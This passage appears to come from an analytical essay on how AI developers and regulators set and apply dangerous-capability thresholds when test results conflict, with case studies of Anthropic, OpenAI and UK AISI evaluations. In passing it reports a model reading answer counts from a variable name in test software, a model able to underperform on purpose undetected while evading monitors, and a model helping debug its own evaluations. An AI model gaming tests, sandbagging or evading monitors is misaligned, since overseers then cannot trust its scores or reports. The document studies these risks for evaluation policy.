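A developer that uses the 5% convention is therefore acting as if a missed crossing were 19 times as bad as a false alarm. For a model that could help someone cause mass casualties, that ratio may well be too low. The experts' 49% would justify safeguards if a miss were about 1.4 times as bad as a false alarm, and the 44% would justify them if a miss were about eight times as bad, even without allowing for weak elicitation.

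The guard band grows slowly as one error becomes worse relative to the other. Going from 19 times as bad to 99 times as bad adds only 3.4 points, so people who disagree widely about this ratio may still accept similar bands. Doubling the standard deviation would double every band in the table, so the precision of the measurement matters at least as much as the exact ratio.

The formula treats every miss as equally serious, although a model just above the threshold may be hardly more dangerous than one just below it. It also leaves out what the developer already knows. OIML shows how to combine a measurement with earlier knowledge by weighting each by its precision. If a developer's past models had true scores averaging 35%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the chance that a model scoring 44% had crossed the threshold would fall from 12% to 4%, and the developer could clear the model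 under the 5% rule.

But past models are a poor guide to a new one that the developer built to be stronger. If the developer expected a true score of around 50%, with the same spread, the chance would be 14%. An evaluator who could choose between these assumptions after testing could pick the one that led to the verdict they wanted.

OIML calls the choice of limits a business or policy decision that depends on the consequences of error. In manufacturing, the company that pays for rejected products can usually estimate the cost of both kinds of error. With a dangerous capability, the developer bears much of the loss from a false alarm, while the public would suffer most of the harm from a miss. A developer that counted only its own losses would therefore choose too narrow a guard band, which is a good reason for a regulator to set or at least review the ratio.

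### Choosing the tolerance before the test

Under the simple rule at the start of this section, a developer that has already seen both scores could pick whichever tolerance gives the verdict it prefers, which can greatly increase the risk of a missed crossing. Suppose the threshold is 50%, a model's true score is 52%, and an automated grader and a group of experts each measure the model without bias on separate sets of 100 tasks. A developer that committed in advance to the experts' score would wrongly place the model below the threshold about 34% of the time. A developer that wanted to avoid safeguards and could pick the tolerance afterwards would need only one of the two scores to be below 50%, which happens about 57% of the time.

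Researchers can change the results this way even when they don't want a particular verdict. Naik and colleagues revised their rules after seeing their first results. The earlier rules put 26 of the 30 agents at level 1 and four at level 2. The revised rules put nine at level 0, 20 at level 1 and one at level 2. Most of the shift came from a new rule for gate features that the judges couldn't assess. The new rule is defensible, because missing evidence shouldn't raise a level, but nobody can tell from the same 30 agents whether it works better. Naik and colleagues disclose the change, report the results under both sets of rules and propose a new study whose protocol they intend to register in advance.

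Advance registration means recording the decision rule before the test in a form that the developer can't change unnoticed. Laboratories already do something similar. ILAC points out that the same measurement can pass with a narrow guard band and fail with a wider one, so it expects the laboratory and its customer to agree on the rule before the measurement.

Several proposals would bring this practice to AI. McCaslin and colleagues give full credit only to reports that say whether the developer registered its interpretation of the possible results in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. They want to prevent "goal-post shifting" by developers with a stake in the result. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends publicly registering thresholds, decision rules and any deviations the evaluators will allow before the run. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) adds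 to this list the sampling strategy and the harm rates the test should be able to detect.

*Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) argues that adjusting a threshold after seeing the outcome introduces selection bias, and that registration exposes the trade-off between blocking safe systems and allowing risky ones. A registered guard band exposes this trade-off for a capability threshold, since anyone who knows the standard deviation can work out the relative weight the developer has assumed for the two errors.

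Registration works best when the rule allows for an inconclusive result. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) sets out such a rule for judging whether an AI research agent has made a useful improvement. The lower confidence limit of the improvement must reach a margin fixed in advance, and unresolved checks make the result inconclusive. Every audit that starts uses up part of a fixed allowance for error, even if unfinished, so researchers can't abandon an unwelcome run and start again without using up more. A developer could adapt this rule by requiring the upper confidence limit of a model's score to be below the threshold. It would also need to register what follows an inconclusive result, because the result for a model with a true score of 49% could remain inconclusive through thousands of tasks.

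Sticking to a registered rule sometimes means reporting a disappointing result. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) tested rules for stopping a language model's reasoning early, using three levels of strictness fixed before the final evaluation. No rule met the strictest level, and the researchers reported this instead of relaxing the level. They had recorded a hash of the protocol, a digital fingerprint that reveals later changes, but kept the protocol itself in their own files. A developer with billions of dollars at stake would be more convincing if it deposited its protocol with an outside body.

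For the invented example, an adequate registration would include the tolerance (5 or 10), the score that prevails when the graders differ by more than that, the guard band, the number of runs, and how the developer will estimate the standard deviation and treat abstentions. The developer could still correct a real fault it found later, such as a broken task, if it published the verdict under the registered rule alongside the new one.

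Registering a tolerance doesn't make it a good one. A developer could register 10 points because it knows from earlier models that its automated grader is strict and will probably keep the score below the threshold. Outsiders could detect this only if the developer also published the grader's past bias and scatter. They also need those figures to judge whether the guard band is wide enough.

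## What developers and official bodies do when measurements conflict

Anthropic and OpenAI set score thresholds for many of their tests, but they don't seem to use a numerical tolerance when the tests conflict. In four cases from 2026, people at the two companies weighed the conflicting results and made an overall judgment, with no visible use of agreement coefficients or equivalence margins. Precaution influenced which scores they counted and which safeguards they added.

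### Claude Opus 4.6 and AI research

The first case comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the company's published account of how it tested the model. One of Anthropic's capability thresholds, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic had chosen benchmark scores in advance below which it could easily rule out that a model had this ability. Opus 4.6 roughly reached those scores and exceeded most of the ones for short tasks.

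Anthropic also surveyed 16 employees, and none believed that Opus 4.6 could fully automate such a job with the elicitation available then or soon after. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, mainly because of this survey and staff impressions of its work on long, complex tasks.

Setting the benchmark scores aside was consistent with the benchmarks' purpose. Like the troubleshooting test that McCaslin and colleagues describe, the benchmarks could be used to rule out a capability but not to confirm it. Short tasks may also require different abilities from a researcher's job, which is the psychometric objection.

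But the survey was weak evidence. Even if 17% of all staff had thought the model could do the job, a random sample of 16 would have included none of them about 5% of the time. The respondents also worked for the same company and had probably seen much of the same evidence, so their unanimity was weaker evidence than agreement among 16 independent people would have been. Some respondents thought Opus 4.6 would qualify if it had powerful enough scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organizes its work. Anthropic had some evidence for this, since an experimental scaffold had more than doubled the model's performance on one automated evaluation.

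The verdict made little difference to the safeguards. Crossing AI R&D-4 would have required a security standard that Anthropic already applied to Opus 4.6, and a written case that the company had identified and reduced the risks from a model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic had promised to write reports meeting the second requirement for every model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that its compliance wouldn't depend on difficult and subjective assessments. It therefore prepared one for Opus 4.6, to publish shortly after the launch. This applies the precautionary view to the safeguards instead of the verdict, which makes sense when the extra safeguard adds little burden. Anthropic has since updated the threshold and lists the change in its August *Risk Report* (2026).

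### Claude Opus 4.6 and biology

Opus 4.6 produced conflicting results on CBRN-4, a threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It did better than Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on a suite of biology tasks covering knowledge, reasoning, applied skills and creativity. In an uplift trial with experts, however, it was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, and participants using it made slightly more critical errors. Some of those errors would have made their protocols fail, so Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the threshold.

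The errors are better evidence for this verdict than the comparison with Opus 4.5, because a slight difference between two models may be due to chance, while a protocol that can't work is directly relevant to the capability the threshold covers. Still, on the precautionary view, the trial gives only a lower bound on the model's capability, because other participants or better prompting might have avoided the errors. Anthropic acknowledged that it had ruled out CBRN-4 less clearly than it would have liked, partly because it knew too little about who might attempt an attack and which capabilities they would need.

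Anthropic followed the precautionary view when it collected scores. It tested several snapshots of the model from different points in training, including some without safety training, and counted every score that any snapshot achieved. But Anthropic gave more weight to the trial, so a high benchmark score wasn't enough to decide the matter.

Anthropic also disclosed that its staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively, under time pressure, to debug the software that was evaluating it. The company considered the risk small. But if a model helps repair several of its own tests, a mistake or deliberate change could shift all their results in the same direction, so agreement between them is weaker evidence that the results are accurate.

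### GPT-6 Astra and biology

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests connected with the "Critical" threshold for biology. OpenAI used two of them for the first time and was retiring the other two. It also tested a "helpful-only" version of Astra, trained not to refuse requests.

| Test | Indicative threshold | GPT-6 Astra | Helpful-only Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
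| Coronavirus cell entry | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Virus evolution (lower is better) | 9.40 | 13.13 | 12.58 | not given |
| Protein binding (retiring) | 30% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| DNA design (retiring) | 90% | 11.3% | not given | 13.7% |

Astra was so far from all four thresholds that no plausible tolerance would change the result. The thresholds themselves are much less certain. OpenAI calls the two new ones preliminary and says they were difficult to set. It chose them after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and for the virus test it also used a baseline from earlier experimental data. Guard bands and confidence intervals don't cover this uncertainty, because they describe errors in the score, not the threshold.

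The protein test also shows why a low score needs investigation. Astra had to find the one protein among five that would bind to a target, without knowing that there was only one. Picking one at random would succeed 20% of the time, so a score of 0.0% may reflect how Astra answered, perhaps by naming several proteins or none, more than what it knew. When OpenAI read the transcripts, it found that some earlier versions of the model had worked out the number of correct answers from a variable name in the test software, which was one of its reasons for retiring the test. OpenAI had begun working on replacements before it tested Astra, so it didn't drop the test to get a better verdict.

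SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, got more mixed results. Astra set new highs on two virology tests (57.8% and 57.7%). It did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on a test about human pathogens (65.9% against 66.5%) and worse on another test (61.6% against 67.6%). The helpful-only version reached 83% of the published performance when it rebuilt biological AI models from research papers, compared with 69% for Sol. It also gave the first answer to earn full marks on a test of evading DNA screening, but SecureBio's experts questioned that answer's efficiency and reliability, so it was unclear whether the approach would work in practice.

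The percentages on the first four tests leave out questions that the model refused to answer. A model that refused 10 of 100 questions and got 52 of the other 90 right would score 57.8%, or 52% if refusals counted as failures. Leaving refusals out is reasonable for a capability test, but it can distort the score if the refused questions are harder or easier than the rest.

SecureBio's results show that Astra had improved at some biological tasks, which is compatible with OpenAI's finding that it was far from the chosen thresholds. In November 2026, OpenAI rated the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, "High" rather than "Critical" for biology. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, doubted that the model deserved the "Critical" rating but wasn't confident, and worried that it might be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI had found that GPT-6 Astra could do this undetected when testers pushed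 it to evade OpenAI's monitors. This makes low scores less reassuring, though it isn't evidence that either model underperformed on purpose on the biology tests.

### GPT-6 Astra and hacking

OpenAI reached the opposite conclusion on hacking, despite some contrary evidence. Under its framework, a model is "Critical" if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a high-level goal.

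Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark that tests whether models can exploit known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine. OpenAI warned that this score might be inflated. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead exploited a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the benchmark from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

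OpenAI's own experts then had Astra attack widely used software, supervising it but giving it no ideas. It broke into a browser after 29 hours. The experts found that this build of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they had Astra adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

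The contrary evidence came from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in Irregular's FrontierCyber suite, and Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included finding previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* breaks the results down by difficulty.

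| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

There were only seven Elite challenges. A model with a 35% chance of solving each would fail all seven about 5% of the time, so the result is consistent with considerable ability. Both models also did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, which suggests that the difficulty labels don't match how difficult the challenges are for models.

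Differences in elicitation may explain part of the conflict. OpenAI's experts gave Astra web access and up to 64 copies of itself to share the work, while Irregular tested it without public internet access. The two organizations may also have meant different things by "hardened". OpenAI rated Astra "Critical". The precautionary view recommends that rating because a confirmed attack on the official release of a browser is stronger evidence that Astra has the ability than seven failures are that it doesn't. How many systems count as "many" under the first condition is still a matter of judgment.

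### The UK's test of the "Critical" rating

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) later provided an outside check. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network. The network has stronger security than AISI's earlier ones, and its designers left no deliberate way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated "High", never succeeded. In AISI's view, the results support the "Critical" rating for both Astra models.

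Sol's failures strengthen this support, because they show that the network wasn't easy for every recent model. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its true success rate on this network is therefore probably at least 78%.

However, repeated runs on one network show how reliably a model can break into that network, not how many others it could break into. Nobody was defending Zero Energy during the test, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. The results are therefore better evidence about the second condition for "Critical", planning and carrying out a new attack, than about the first, which concerns many real systems. They support OpenAI's decision in hindsight, but they appeared three months after the company released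 GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI had relied on this check, a false "High" rating would have gone uncorrected for those three months.

For biology, hacking and AI self-improvement, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the evaluations used to assess the threshold separately from "additional informational assessments". This makes it somewhat easier to tell whether a conflicting result had any formal role. The separation would be more useful if OpenAI published both lists before testing, because it could otherwise move an evaluation with an awkward result to the second list.

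### What reporting rules ask for

None of these verdicts depended on a minimum level of agreement between graders, and the main reporting standard, STREAM (proposed by McCaslin and colleagues), wouldn't have required one. Under its summary checklist, a report should state how far human graders agreed with each other or, if a language model graded the answers, whether anyone compared it with human graders or other automated ones, but the checklist sets no minimum for either.

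STREAM deliberately sets no minimum level of agreement, because McCaslin and colleagues designed it to judge how well a developer reports its evaluations, not how good the evaluations are. A developer could report a kappa of 0.15 and still satisfy the item on human agreement. Readers who know the kappa can apply a stricter standard, which they couldn't do if they knew only that the grader "passed". A single minimum would also have the problems of fixed cutoffs.

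STREAM also asks for other information that would help readers understand conflicting results: scores under alternative testing conditions, differences between the human and AI versions of a test, and notable disagreements about what the results mean. Anthropic partly met the last of these requests when it disclosed that some of the surveyed employees thought better scaffolding would be enough. If publishing a detail could help someone misuse a model, the developer can show it to an independent third party, who then confirms it in the report.

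European rules are no more specific about graders. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU AI Act gives developers a loose set of risks to assess without saying which technical evaluations provide meaningful evidence. Because the Act doesn't choose the tests, it can hardly set how closely their graders must agree. The Code of Practice adds the demands on elicitation described earlier, but it doesn't define "state of the art" numerically. The United States belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose guide advises evaluators to check automated scores against human judgments but leaves them to decide how closely the two must match.

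Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) recommends ways to design, run and report tests. But it defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, not of specific capabilities. A tolerance suited to one kind of test may not suit the other, because a lenient grader errs in opposite directions in the two.

Without an official minimum, researchers tend to choose their own standard for agreement. Emmerson and colleagues tested 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 safety benchmarks and used human disagreement as the standard. Their two automated graders agreed with people at a kappa of 0.78 to 0.82, similar to the agreement between two people. One grader refused to score 12 of the sampled responses, so its kappa is based on fewer responses.

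They scored each item under several conditions, such as different wordings. When they counted only each item's lowest safety score instead of the average, the models' overall scores fell by 14 to 37 points. Some of that fall is probably noise, but the choice between an average and a worst case could still change a model's rating by more than most of the tolerances discussed so far.

### The dispute over expert judgment

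The best argument for leaving the verdict to experts is that they notice problems no formula was written to detect. OpenAI's experts saw that the browser in their test lacked some of its usual protections. Researchers reading transcripts found the variable name that revealed part of an answer, and SecureBio's reviewers doubted an answer that had earned full marks. An agreement coefficient would not have detected any of these problems. A formula fixed in advance also can't account for unexpected kinds of evidence, such as a model recalling one flaw but failing to exploit another.

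The argument against such a judgment is that outsiders can't check it. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes this case about the risk of humans losing control of AI, but much of it also applies to capability thresholds. Cotra, who has worked on investigations at the evaluator METR but writes in a personal capacity, argues that companies' claims about this risk are too general for anyone to verify or disprove, so sending in auditors to verify them would achieve little. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to produce more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as possible.

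On this view, publishing the evidence has three benefits. Companies can learn in detail what their competitors do and try it themselves. Scientists outside the industry, who would suffer from a catastrophe but gain less from rapid progress, can join the debate about standards. And readers can judge how carefully the evaluators investigated, which they couldn't do from a verdict alone. This makes it harder for a company to hire a friendly evaluator.

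Anthropic's August risk report argues that a severe and pervasive form of hidden misalignment is "very unlikely", and supports this with four narrower claims that it is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". A reader needs to see the evidence to judge whether the four weaker claims add up to the stronger one, because that depends on how far they rely on the same evidence.

Critics have also objected to how much discretion Anthropic's policy leaves the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that the policy's central principle is trust, because it relies on flexibility and a "strong argument", and the company can change it at any time. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to mostly do what it believes is right, but sees little in the policy that would bind the company.

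Anthropic has begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's, instead of publishing all its evidence. The company explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of the evidence could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. METR will publish its conclusions, and Anthropic can't veto them, though it can require narrow redactions.

These terms are a clear improvement on earlier ones. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had access only to the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Still, a reviewer who sees only the developer's report can check its reasoning but not the data behind it.

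Giving evaluators access only partly answers Cotra's objection, because the public then has to trust the evaluator's judgment instead of the developer's. Cotra accepts that complete openness is impossible. METR published its methods for investigating the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but not its prompts or code.

Another option is to keep the judgment but make its weights visible. On the dashboard that Emmerson and colleagues built, users can choose how much a model's general capability counts against its safety score. If *s* is the safety score, *c* the capability score and *w* the weight on capability, the overall score is:

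*s*^(1 − *w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

A model with a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 60 gets a rating of 80 if capability has no weight, about 57 if the two count equally, and 40 if only capability counts. Comparing these results shows how much the rating depends on the choice of weight, though the formula doesn't determine which weight is right. A developer could similarly publish the verdict it would have reached on a capability threshold with more weight on the benchmarks or on the human trial.

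The need for secrecy can justify withholding a working exploit or a detailed laboratory protocol, but it is a poor reason to withhold the number of runs, the answers to a staff survey, or the four counts that show where an automated grader and human experts disagreed. Those figures would rarely help an attacker, and an outsider could use them to check whether a different tolerance changes the verdict.
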